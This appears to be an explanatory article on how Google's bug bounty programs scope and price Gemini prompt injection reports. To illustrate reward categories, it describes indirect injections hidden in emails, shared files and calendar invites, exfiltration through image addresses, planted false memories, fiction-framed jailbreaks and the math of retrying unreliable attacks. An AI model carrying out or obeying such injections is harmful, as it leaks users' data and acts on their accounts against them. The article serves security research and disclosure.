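# How Google's bug bounty programs judge Gemini prompt injection reports

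## Prompt injection and Google's bug bounty programs

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that makes a large language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Google uses the name Gemini for both its language models and the assistant app that runs on them. Like all current language models, Gemini is vulnerable to prompt injection. Google pays outside researchers to find security flaws in its products through bug bounty programs, which it calls Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs). Since October 2023, it has offered rewards for some prompt injections. Roughly, Google pays when an injection steals a victim's data or acts on a victim's account, and does not pay when the injection only changes what Gemini says.

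### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, an older attack, helps explain the problem. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly built site passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

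David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model offers no such separation. A model works on one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved document all sit in that sequence. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate might hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. Nothing built into the model marks that line as part of the CV rather than the recruiter's instructions. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, or put markers around the documents. Both measures help, but the model still has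 no built-in boundary between instructions and documents, and an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

Google's own researchers describe the weakness in much the same terms. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, write the model's output as

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

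where M is the model, x_user the user's request, d_priv some private data from the conversation or from a tool, and x_adv the attacker's text. The important part is "combine", which produces a single prompt. The attack succeeds if y contains a working call to a function of the attacker's choice with d_priv inside it, for example a command that forwards the private text to the attacker. The attacker works partly blind, knowing neither the private data nor the earlier conversation, and so needs wording that works across many possible inboxes and requests. In practice that means trying candidate wordings on made-up conversations with made-up secrets and keeping whatever succeeds most often.

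In some cases, models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, which makes sense because an injection is an instruction. Training Gemini on examples of attacks made it more resistant without noticeably harming its performance on other tasks. But nobody can list every possible attack in advance, and Shi and colleagues do not consider training enough on its own. They tested the model without the further safeguards that surround the Gemini people use, which a researcher seeking a bounty also has to get past.

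### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the malicious text in their own session. Someone might tell Gemini to ignore its setup and print the hidden opening instructions Google gave it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid, and Shi and colleagues class it as a type of direct injection. A user might get Gemini to write hate speech by presenting the request as a scene from a novel.

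In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a shared file or a calendar invite. Shi and colleagues consider a user who regularly asks Gemini to "summarise and categorise my unread emails". An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing a command to forward private emails. When Gemini fetches the unread messages, it reads the command and forwards the private ones to the attacker. The user may never notice the command.

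An indirect injection has a victim other than the attacker, while a direct one can normally harm only the person who types it. The DeepMind report also distinguishes safety from security. In its example, how often a battery fails by itself is a question of safety, and how easily an attacker can make it fail remotely is a question of security. Bug bounties mostly cover security problems of this kind, so a jailbreak that only produces objectionable text in the jailbreaker's own session fits them badly. Google wants such complaints sent through the feedback channel inside its products.

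### What Gemini can reach in a Google account

A prompt injection does limited harm if Gemini can only produce text. David C says that once a model can use tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The possible damage therefore depends roughly on which tools Gemini can use.

Google tells users on a help page for Workspace, its suite of office products, that Gemini can summarize and find information in Gmail, Docs and Drive, create and manage Calendar events, add and edit entries in Google Tasks, and create notes in Keep. Google's *Connect your Workspace apps with the Gemini app* (2025) suggests everyday requests, such as asking for a particular document in Drive, a summary of unread emails, or the notes for an upcoming meeting.

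Many people get these connections without asking for them. According to Google's guidance for administrators, they control whether an organization's users can connect Gemini to their Workspace content. But when the feature left its test phase, Google (2025) told administrators that access was on by default unless they had already acted on the setting. According to Ammon News' *Google will comb through your Gmail inbox if you ask it* (2026), in June 2026 Google let Ask Gemini in Drive, an assistant inside its file storage service, also draw on Gmail conversations, by default where administrators had already turned on Gemini in Drive.

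Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it, and the assistant that reads the message can also search the owner's files and change the owner's calendar. Sometimes it can also control things outside the account. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives the example of a manipulated Calendar entry that opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off. One proposed defense, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to limit the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, a model reading a stranger's email could not manage the owner's calendar, because the stranger isn't allowed to. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would also block some useful requests, such as turning an emailed invitation into a calendar event.

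### How a bug report becomes a payment

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay researchers who privately report real, new flaws and give it time to fix them. Under Google's general VRP rules, researchers may test only against their own accounts, and they usually lose the reward if they disclose a bug publicly before Google has had a chance to fix it.

According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a new report first goes through triage, usually within a few days, when security staff review it and give it a priority. A security engineer then tries to reproduce the problem and assess its impact, which can take a couple of weeks. If the engineer thinks the report deserves action, they file a bug with the product team and the report's status becomes "Accepted". Otherwise the status usually becomes "Won't fix", which can mean that the product is working as intended, that the impact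 is so small that Google has decided to accept the risk, or that Google found the issue before the report arrived. If a researcher has already reported the same issue, the status becomes "Duplicate".

An accepted report does not always earn a reward. It goes to the reward panel, a group of senior Google security staff who meet every week. They usually decide within two to three weeks and need not wait for the fix. They can still find that the report is out of scope, a duplicate, or a description of intended behavior. Google explains in *Our Rewards Philosophy* that the panel starts from the most dangerous attack its members can think of. The panel may therefore rate a bug higher than its finder did, but Google still expects every report to contain a valid attack scenario. Panel members lower the rating if the attack needs a very unlikely action by the victim or depends on another undiscovered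 bug, and they pay only once a quorum agrees. Google says that publicity and legal risk play no part.

Google receives around 200 reports a week. About 90 percent of submissions are invalid, according to *Bug Hunter University*, Google's guide for researchers. These figures are not specific to AI products, but they show the conditions under which someone at Google first reads a prompt injection report. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its separate bounty program for open-source software because of a surge of automated submissions that were mostly invalid, as reported by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The pause affects projects such as Go and Angular, not Gemini. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

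A triager who closes many reports will sometimes close a valid one. Researchers who think Google wrongly closed their report can argue their case on the original report, and Google promises to consider the argument and reply.

Publication is the last step and is optional. A researcher can ask Google to publish a report on its public site, but only reports with the status "Fixed" are eligible, and Google may decline. When Google closes an injection report as "Won't fix", outsiders learn of it only if the researcher or a journalist writes about it elsewhere, so anyone comparing Google's decisions has to work from an unrepresentative sample.

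### From web bugs to a program for AI

Google announced a bounty program for its web applications on 1 November 2010, building on one for the Chrome browser from earlier that year (Prince, 2010, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*). Google's *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* (2012) calls the program a big success, and it has run continuously ever since. A typical target is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. A programmer can find the part of the code that contains such a bug and fix it.

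Google added generative AI to its bug bounty rules on 26 October 2023, three months after it and other companies made voluntary AI commitments at the White House. Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that generative AI raised concerns that traditional digital security did not, and that outside researchers could help find the problems. Under the criteria it published the same day, Google (2023) would reward, among other things, injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. It would not reward jailbreaks in a user's own session or issues it already knew about.

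These reports went to the Abuse VRP, which handles a different kind of problem from cross-site scripting. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a feature and call for protections against misuse. One example of an abuse risk is a technique for raising or lowering a Google Maps listing's score with many fake reviews. Prompt injection has features of both. Like an abuse risk, it arises from what makes the product useful, and no patch removes it. But an email that makes Gemini leak an inbox looks like a conventional security vulnerability to the inbox's owner.

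Two years later, on 6 October 2025, Google announced a separate program for AI, the AI VRP (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). It covers both security and abuse issues under a single set of rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a report belongs in the program if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the problem. One panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest reward available under either the security or the abuse table.

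When Google introduced its new AI bug bounty program, two of its security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, wrote that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that there had been confusion about how Google handled AI abuse issues, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* also listed clarity about scope among the program's benefits to researchers.

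Under the AI VRP, Google pays for theft or tampering that a researcher achieves through a prompt injection, but not for the injection itself. Some confusion about this remained after the announcement. TechRadar and Infosecurity Magazine were each partly right: TechRadar listed prompt injections among the vulnerabilities the program covers, while Infosecurity Magazine said they were out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not want).

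Researchers and Google disagree about what the bug bounty programs should pay for. Google rewards reports that demonstrate harm. Critics say the injection itself is the flaw, because a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email has already failed, whatever those instructions are. David C's account, which treats injection as its own class of vulnerability, gives this view some support.

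## Deciding whether a finding is in scope

Google runs several bug bounty programs, which cover different products and kinds of harm. A researcher who has found a prompt injection needs to know which program covers the product and whether that program pays for what the injection did. According to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, staff first decide whether a report describes a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue.

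### Choosing the program

The AI VRP covers the AI features that most people use. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists those in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, followed by AI Studio (a site where developers try out Google's models), Jules (a coding agent) and the less central Workspace applications. The program also covers AI features in other Google products, with some exceptions. A finding is in scope only if the model is integral to the problem, so an ordinary web bug on Gemini's site belongs in the general Google VRP.

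Google Cloud, which rents computing and software to companies, has its own program, the Cloud VRP. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers, in principle, all Google Cloud products and web services that handle somewhat sensitive user data. It excludes Workspace, so an injection that arrives through Gmail is outside this program, even if the victim reads the email at work. Researchers also aren't authorized to test applications that Google's customers host on its cloud. If a shop builds a support chatbot on Gemini and hosts it there, only the shop can authorize someone to attack it.

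Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that companies buy from Google Cloud and connect to their own data, probably belongs in the Cloud VRP. The March 2025 rules do not name it, but their wording is broad enough to cover it. However, it might also count as one of the "other" AI features in the AI VRP.

AI features in the Chrome browser fall under the Chrome VRP. Google added reward categories for them, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. It later clarified that the rewards extend to serious breaches of a security boundary involving Chrome's agentic capabilities (its ability to act on web pages for the user), according to VPNCentral's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025*. One such boundary normally stops a website from reading what another website shows the same user. A hidden instruction on a web page would breach it if it made Chrome's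 agent copy a message from the user's webmail into a form on the attacker's site.

Findings in open-source software are harder to classify because of the pause that began in October 2026. The pause applies only to product vulnerabilities, which are bugs in the software itself, such as a file parser that corrupts memory. In April, Google had already stopped rewarding these in its two lower tiers of projects. *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026) explains that the program still accepts supply chain reports, which concern how Google builds and ships its software. An exposed password for publishing a package is one example.

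*Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google directs flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to the AI VRP. The article doesn't mention Gemini CLI, but it should qualify because it is an open-source tool that lets programmers use Gemini from the command line. So if a malicious file in a code repository made Gemini CLI run an attacker's commands, the report should go to the AI VRP, and the October pause should not affect it.

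Some findings fit two programs. The open-source program also covers the automated workflows in Google's repositories. If one of these workflows used a model to sort incoming bug reports, and a line in one report made the model reveal a publishing password, the finding would be both a prompt injection and a supply chain problem.

A researcher who picks the wrong program should lose little by it. In early 2025, Google advised people who were unsure which program to use to report to the general VRP. Under the Cloud VRP's rules, Google passes a report to another program's panel if it qualifies for a reward there, so that the researcher gets the highest possible payment.

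### The eight categories of the AI VRP

Within the AI VRP, Google looks mainly at what an attack achieves. It has eight categories, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. S and A appear to stand for security and abuse. The definitions below date from the program's launch in October 2025 and follow SecurityWeek and Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a digest of a ZDNET article. The examples for S1, S2 and A2 also come from Briefly, and the other examples are illustrations.

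| Category | What the attack does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | An indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door |
| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive data without the victim's approval | An indirect injection sends summaries of someone's email to the attacker |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML (the code of a web page) on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning that a user wrote it | A fake sign-in box appears on a page that an AI feature built and Google hosts |
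| A2: Model theft | Extracts a model's complete, confidential parameters | An exposed Google programming interface gives them away |
| A3: Context manipulation | Persistently alters a victim's AI environment without much action by the victim | A shared document plants a false "memory" that Gemini uses in later chats |
| A4: Access control bypass | Extracts data from a resource that should be inaccessible | An AI feature reveals the title of a file that the person asking cannot open |
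| A5: Unauthorized product use | Turns on features on Google's servers without authorization | Someone uses a paid Gemini feature on a free account |
| A6: Denial of service | Persistently stops an AI product from working | A calendar invite makes Gemini fail whenever the victim opens it |

Most reports of indirect injection will aim for S1 or S2, and the wording of those definitions can decide the outcome. A rogue action needs a "clear security impact", which unlocking a front door plainly has. heise online describes the category more loosely, as also covering changes that do "something undesirable", and its example of a calendar entry that switches the lights on and off is more of a nuisance than a danger. A researcher with such a finding would benefit from looking for a more harmful action that the same injection can trigger.

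The short definition of S2 includes the phrase "without the victim's approval", but it doesn't make clear whether clicking "yes" on a confirmation counts as approval. If Gemini asks the user to confirm before it sends an email, and the attack works only when the user clicks "yes", Google could argue that the user approved the leak. The researcher could reply that a user who thought they were confirming something else didn't approve the leak.

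A1, the phishing category, requires HTML that stays on a Google-branded site, reaches other users, and makes for a convincing attack. A misleading injected answer in one person's Gemini chat doesn't qualify, even though it could easily trick that person into handing over passwords or money.

A3 comes closest to covering attacks that only influence what Gemini tells someone. It requires the change to persist, so a planted instruction that distorts only one summary would not count, but one saved to the assistant's memory could. The condition about the victim's actions also rules out attacks in which the victim carries out most of the steps, for example by pasting a long block of the attacker's text into Gemini.

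A4 overlaps with S2, since both involve data the attacker shouldn't have. S2 already covers sensitive personal data, so A4 presumably covers less sensitive material. A2 and A5 usually harm Google itself, which loses a trade secret or a subscription fee.

The list may not be complete, since Infosecurity Magazine describes the qualifying vulnerabilities as "including, but not limited to" several of these categories. A researcher whose finding fits none of them can still argue to Google that it is in scope, but without a definition to cite.

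### How the 2023 rules differed

Before the AI VRP, researchers used a table that Google published in October 2023. It was still in the Abuse VRP rules in March 2025, with almost the same wording. Google based it on the experience of its AI red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. Unlike the 2025 categories, which mostly describe results, the table grouped reports mainly by technique: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation of models, adversarial perturbation (inputs crafted to make a model err) and model theft.

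One of the two kinds of prompt injection that the 2023 table accepted had to be "invisible to victims" and change the state of the victim's account or assets. The published 2025 definition of a rogue action has no visibility condition and instead requires a clear security impact. This seems a better test, because a visible command at the bottom of a very long email will do just as much damage as a hidden one if the recipient only reads Gemini's summary. Invisibility may still help a report, because heise online's coverage of the 2025 launch listed invisible injections among the qualifying bugs.

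The other kind was an injection into a tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect users. The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV would be an example if the recruiter used a Google tool and the instruction kept other candidates from getting an interview. None of the eight 2025 categories clearly covers this, because the applicant has not stolen data or changed anyone's account. Google may have decided that such cases are rare in its own products, or it may still accept them outside the listed categories.

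The 2025 rules have a separate category, near the top of the list, for prompt injections that leak a victim's emails or files. In 2023, no row described this kind of attack, so a researcher had to rely on a general row for any behavior that clearly met Google's standards for a valid security or abuse issue.

Under the old table, extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything, counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information. People often post extracted system prompts online, but most of these would have earned no reward under this rule because instructions about tone and formatting aren't sensitive. The 2025 categories do not mention system prompts, though extracting one that contained a working password might now qualify under A4.

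Google set similar conditions for other techniques. It accepted hidden triggers in a model and attacks on a model's training data only if the model's output was then used to change a victim's account or data. It accepted inputs that reliably fool a model only if they defeated a security control, such as a filter for malicious files. It accepted model theft only if the attack extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model.

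The 2023 table excluded hallucinations and other factual errors, as well as jailbreaks in a user's own session. Google also rejected uses of AI to do something harmful that was already possible by other means, such as finding the answer to a dangerous question when it was already online. The AI VRP still excluded jailbreaks, and Google gave more of its reasons when it launched the program.

### Why Google excludes content issues

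Google uses the term "content issues" for complaints about what a model says, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and copyright problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these should go through the feedback button in Google's products because it records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. The fix is then long-term safety training across the whole model.

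The other reason is that Google's VRP exists mainly to encourage direct reports of security and abuse problems and to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for them, according to a Google statement quoted by SecurityWeek. A bounty program handles reports one at a time, which works much better for a missing permission check than for a model's tendency to give bad advice when someone frames the question as fiction. One transcript shows that the tendency exists but not how common it is, and staff can learn more from patterns across many complaints.

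The second reason is stronger. A researcher can easily include the model version, the date and the full conversation in a report, and Google could require them on its form. But Google would still have to decide what counts as a new jailbreak. If one person succeeds with a story about a chemist and another with a story about a chemist's apprentice, it isn't obvious whether Google has received two bugs or one. Paying for each would reward small variations on a weakness that Google can reduce only gradually. Google doesn't give this reason in its launch announcement, but it follows from how the attacks work.

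The case for the feedback button is weaker when an attacker uses an indirect injection to change what Gemini tells someone else. Better training may still be part of the fix, but a victim who believes a false answer has no reason to press the button, and the attacker won't press it. The researcher who discovers the method may be the only person able to report it.

### Whether prompt injections are in scope

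Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek both reported at the launch that prompt injections were out of scope. But according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's list of qualifying bugs included the door and email attacks in the table above, which are both prompt injections.

Google's Kotheimer and Di Bartolo have since been more explicit, describing the program as covering data exfiltration and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference. The blanket exclusion in the news reports therefore makes sense only for injections that merely produce unwanted content.

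A good first guess is that indirect injections are in scope and direct ones are not, but there are exceptions to both. An indirect injection that only makes Gemini answer in rhyme harms nobody and fits no category. A direct injection can qualify if it harms someone other than the person typing it. Under the 2023 rule on system prompts, one kind of direct injection was in scope, provided the system prompt contained sensitive information. Under the 2025 categories, a direct injection might qualify if it makes Gemini return data from a file the user has no right to open, or switches on a feature they haven't paid for.

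### Six findings sorted by the rules

These six findings are hypothetical. The answers apply the October 2025 categories and assume that each finding is new, works reliably and does not concern a weakness Google already knows about.

1. A researcher tells Gemini that they are an apprentice locksmith and gets instructions for opening a lock that it had at first refused to give. This is a jailbreak in the researcher's own session, so it is out of scope and belongs in the feedback tool. The same instructions are probably in a library book, which would have been another ground for refusal under the 2023 table.

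2. Hidden text in a shared Drive document tells Gemini to find the victim's latest email and put its contents into the web address of an image. When the victim asks about the document, their browser tries to load the image and so sends the email's contents to the attacker's server. This is sensitive data exfiltration (S2). The victim asked a question about a document and never agreed to send anything to anyone.

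3. A calendar invite makes Gemini add "buy milk" to the victim's list in Google Tasks. The attack changes the victim's data, which is half of the definition of a rogue action (S1), but a shopping reminder has no clear security impact. As it stands, Google would probably reject the report. If the same invite could make Gemini delete the victim's appointments, the researcher would have a much better case.

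4. White text on a white background in an email makes Gemini's summary warn that the recipient's account has been hacked and that they should call a certain number, which belongs to the attacker. The attack could cost the victim a lot of money, but Gemini leaks no data and changes nothing in the account. Nor is it phishing enablement (A1), because the attacker has not planted HTML on a Google site. It probably falls outside the categories, and researchers have strongly disputed refusals of this kind.

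5. A similar email makes Gemini save the attacker's number to its memory as Google's support line. Weeks later, when the victim asks for help with their account, Gemini gives them that number. The lie is the same as in the previous finding, but it now persists, which brings the attack within context manipulation (A3). The researcher would still have to show that the victim did little more than use Gemini normally.

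6. On Gemini's website, changing a number in the web address opens another person's conversation. This is a serious leak, but nobody has to interact with the model to exploit it. It is a conventional authorization flaw, which makes it a matter for the general Google VRP even though the stolen text is a conversation with an AI.

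## Setting the severity and the reward

Once Google accepts a prompt injection report, the reward panel decides how much to pay. Until October 2025, the panel based rewards for AI findings on how much harm an attack could do and how likely the attack was. It now starts from the kind of harm and the product affected. The same finding can earn very different amounts under the two methods, mostly because the old one gave much more weight to likelihood.

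### The grid of impact and probability

Under the Abuse VRP, the panel rated each attack high, medium or low for impact and for probability. Google published a reward for each combination:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
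| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall of fame credit only |

The odd amounts are a hacker joke, in which 1337 spells "leet", or elite.

Impact meant the harm the attack could do to users, including privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of users at risk. The panel judged probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a correct guess at the victim's ID or earlier access to the victim's device or account. It also considered how likely the victim was to discover the attack.

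Lowering the impact or the probability rating by one level reduces the reward by the same amount, and the reductions are large. An attack with high impact and low probability earned $1,337, about a tenth of the top reward. A researcher who had shown that an attack could steal someone's whole inbox could therefore lose nine-tenths of the money if Google rated the attack as unlikely.

A well-made indirect injection should rate highly for probability under Google's definition. The attacker usually needs only the victim's email address, and the victim may never see the hidden text. But Google reserved the right to pay less for attacks that need "unusual user interaction". If an attack needs the victim to click something, the panel could therefore count that click against the report twice, by rating the attack as less probable and by reducing the reward.

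Google did not design these amounts for AI. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own bounty data, reports that rewards in the Abuse VRP had been similar since 2022, the year before the program began taking AI reports. The method suits fake reviews on Google Maps, which matter only if spammers find them worth posting in bulk. Google told researchers that abuse reports could take longer to assess because staff had to study the motives and incentives of likely abusers. This is harder to do for an attack on a single inbox, because a stalker needs only one victim and doesn't care whether the attack would be profitable at scale.

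### The AI VRP's reward table

The AI VRP's reward table has no probability scale. The base reward depends on the category of the attack and the product tier. News coverage of the October 2025 launch gave these amounts:

| Category | Base reward |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Up to $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard products |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in other products |
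| Phishing enablement, model theft, context manipulation | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass, unauthorized product use | Between $100 and $5,000 |
| Denial of service | $100 in standard products |

The amounts in the first two rows come from SecurityWeek. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the $5,000 limit for all three categories in the third row. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) gives the same limit for phishing and model theft. The range for access control bypass and unauthorized use comes from SQ Magazine, and the $100 for denial of service comes from *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025).

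Google does not appear to have changed these amounts since, although it has revised other programs. SecurityWeek reported that Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million in 2026. That reward is for a lasting compromise of the security chip in Pixel phones that requires no action by the victim.

For data exfiltration, the maximum reward is the same in flagship and standard products. This makes sense because stolen data is just as private whichever product leaks it. The larger drop in reward is between exfiltration and the categories below it. An injection that leaks one sensitive email can earn three times as much as one that plants lasting false information in Gemini's memory, even if the victim later loses their savings because of it.

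Google's top rewards for rogue actions are $20,000 in flagship AI products and $15,000 in standard ones. The February 2025 version of its general VRP rules offered the same amounts for cross-site scripting, a familiar web attack, on its most sensitive domains and on the next tier. Both attacks act through a victim who is already logged in.

Google paid more for a broken permission check that let an attacker fetch other people's data directly. On domains that hold particularly sensitive data, such a flaw earned $20,000 if it exposed confidential user information, and $50,000 if the information was in Google's most sensitive class of personal data. A Gemini injection that leaks the same information has a base reward of at most $15,000. Part of the difference is probably justified, because an attacker who exploits a broken permission check doesn't have to wait for the victim to ask Gemini anything.

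### Bonuses and deductions

The AI VRP uses "the same report quality and novelty bonus multipliers" as the general VRP, according to a Google statement quoted by Miliani. These can raise the reward for one report to $30,000. In February 2025, Google paid 1.5 times the base amount for a report of exceptional quality, the base amount for a good one and half the base amount for a poor one. The 1.5 multiplier alone would raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. The February rules did not include a novelty multiplier, so it isn't clear how much novelty adds.

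To count as exceptional, a report must propose a patch or effective mitigation and analyze the root cause in a way that helps Google find similar flaws. This is harder for prompt injection than for a web bug, because nobody outside Google can retrain Gemini and every injection has the same root cause, which is that the model confuses data with instructions. A researcher would do better to explain which part of the product let the injection cause harm. For example, if Gemini's answers can load images from any web address, the report could propose allowing only a list of trusted addresses.

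The general rules also include downgrades, each of which lowers the reward by a fixed step. The panel can apply one if the impact is minor, if the attacker needs prior access to something belonging to the victim, or if the victim has to do a lot. It can apply another if it thinks a possible attack is unexploitable in practice. The steps vary in size. In Google's examples, $10,000 drops to $7,500, $5,000 to $3,133.70 and $500 to $200.

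Google's statement about the AI VRP mentions the multipliers but not the downgrades, though the panel probably applies something similar. Wang and colleagues explain that the amounts in Google's reward tables are maximums, which reviewers adjust for factors such as the attack's limitations and how exploitable the flaw is. Likelihood therefore probably still affects AI rewards, but as a deduction rather than as half of the basis for the amount.

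### Pricing a leak from a shared file

Suppose an attacker shares a file containing hidden instructions. When Gemini reads the file, it leaks the victim's latest email to the attacker's server. The report is new and of good quality, and the attack works every time. The panel begins with the most dangerous scenario it can think of, so it would probably assume that the email contains something valuable, such as a password reset link.

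The table below gives the reward for this finding in the Gemini app, which is a flagship product, and in a hypothetical AI feature of a minor Google product in the "other" tier. The old grid had no tiers, but the number of users at risk counted toward impact, so the minor product gets a medium impact rating. The probability ratings are guesses: high for the first row, medium for the second and low for the third.

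| What the victim must do | Old grid, Gemini app | Old grid, minor product | AI VRP, Gemini app | AI VRP, minor product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a summary of recent files | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Open the attacker's file and ask about it | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Open the file, ask about it and click a link in the answer | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | About $11,250 | $7,500 |

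The AI VRP amounts in the last row assume one downgrade for significant user interaction. In Google's example, a downgrade reduces a $10,000 reward to $7,500. The example doesn't cover a $15,000 reward, so the table assumes the same 25% cut.

Under the old grid, the reward depends most on the judgment about probability. Requiring the victim to open a file and click a link cuts the reward from as much as $13,337 to $1,337, although the attacker steals the same email. Moving the attack to the minor product reduces it less. Under the AI VRP, requiring those actions cuts the reward by about a quarter, and moving to the minor product cuts it by a third. In a standard-tier product, such as AI Studio, the maximum would not fall.

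The most important judgment under the AI VRP is which category the finding belongs to. If the victim's last click were on a confirmation box and the panel counted it as approval, the $15,000 reward could drop to zero. The researcher could argue that the finding was a rogue action, worth up to $20,000, if the injection leaked the email by sending it from the victim's account.

Report quality also affects the reward, and researchers have more control over it. With the same multipliers as in the general VRP, a poor report of the leak in the first row would earn $7,500 and an exceptional one would earn $22,500.

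For a finding like this, the new method is better for researchers, and probably fairer. Under the old grid, researchers had little chance of winning an argument about probability, because Google knows how often people ask Gemini to summarize their files and researchers can only guess. Whether the victim approved a leak is easier to argue, because both sides can look at the same confirmation box. But a finding that narrowly misses a valuable category can lose its whole reward.

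### When the model obeys only sometimes

A real injection may not work every time, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Google's definition of probability in the Abuse VRP did not cover how often an injection works.

Suppose Gemini obeys a malicious email 5 percent of the time. A single email will probably fail, but the attacker can send more. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

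1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 5 percent chance of working, an attacker who sends one person 20 emails has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and 45 emails raise that to 90 percent. An attacker who doesn't care whose data they steal could instead send one email to each of 10,000 people. If Gemini read them all, the attacker would steal data from about 500 people.

The victim might notice the repeated attempts, however. Suppose that on each attempt there is a chance p that the attack succeeds and a separate chance q that the victim notices and puts a stop to it. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is then

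p / (p + q)

If p is 5 percent and q is 1 percent, the attacker succeeds 83 percent of the time. That falls to 50 percent if q is also 5 percent, and to 20 percent if q is 20 percent. An unreliable injection that fails silently can therefore be almost as dangerous as a reliable one. An injection that prints the attacker's commands on the screen when it fails is much less useful to the attacker. Google was right to count the chance of discovery toward probability, because for a patient attacker it can matter as much as the success rate.

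These calculations make retrying look easier than it often is. If one of Google's filters catches an email, it will probably catch an identical one, though the attacker can change the wording and practice on their own account first. Retries help most with attacks that require little from the victim. Someone who asks Gemini to summarize their unread email every morning gives the attacker a new chance every day, but if the victim has to open a particular file, the attacker needs a new pretext each time.

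One example in Google's general rules is a cross-site scripting flaw, on an acquired company's website, that works only after a million web requests. The panel lowers the base reward from $500 to $200 because of poor exploitability, then pays $300 because the report is exceptional. A computer can send a million requests with little human effort, but that is still far more than 45 emails. By this standard, an injection that works 5 percent of the time should lose no more than one step.

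Under the same rules, however, a report with poor exploitability may also get a lower quality rating, or Google may not accept it, depending on how likely the flaw is to affect another user. Doubts about reliability could therefore reduce the base reward or the multiplier, or lead Google to reject the report.

One OpenAI program requires the behavior to be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. A fixed threshold lets researchers know what qualifies. It also saves staff time, because an engineer who tries an attack with a 5 percent success rate ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing. But the threshold excludes attacks like this, which would probably succeed at least once in 20 emails. A better rule might be to ask researchers for the number of successes in a stated number of attempts, and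 then base the reward on the attack's chance of success after a realistic number of retries.

### How often attackers use injections

The panel could also judge likelihood by what attackers actually do. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a survey of indirect prompt injections on the public web, provides some evidence. Google's staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so the staff then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page. Finally, people checked the results.

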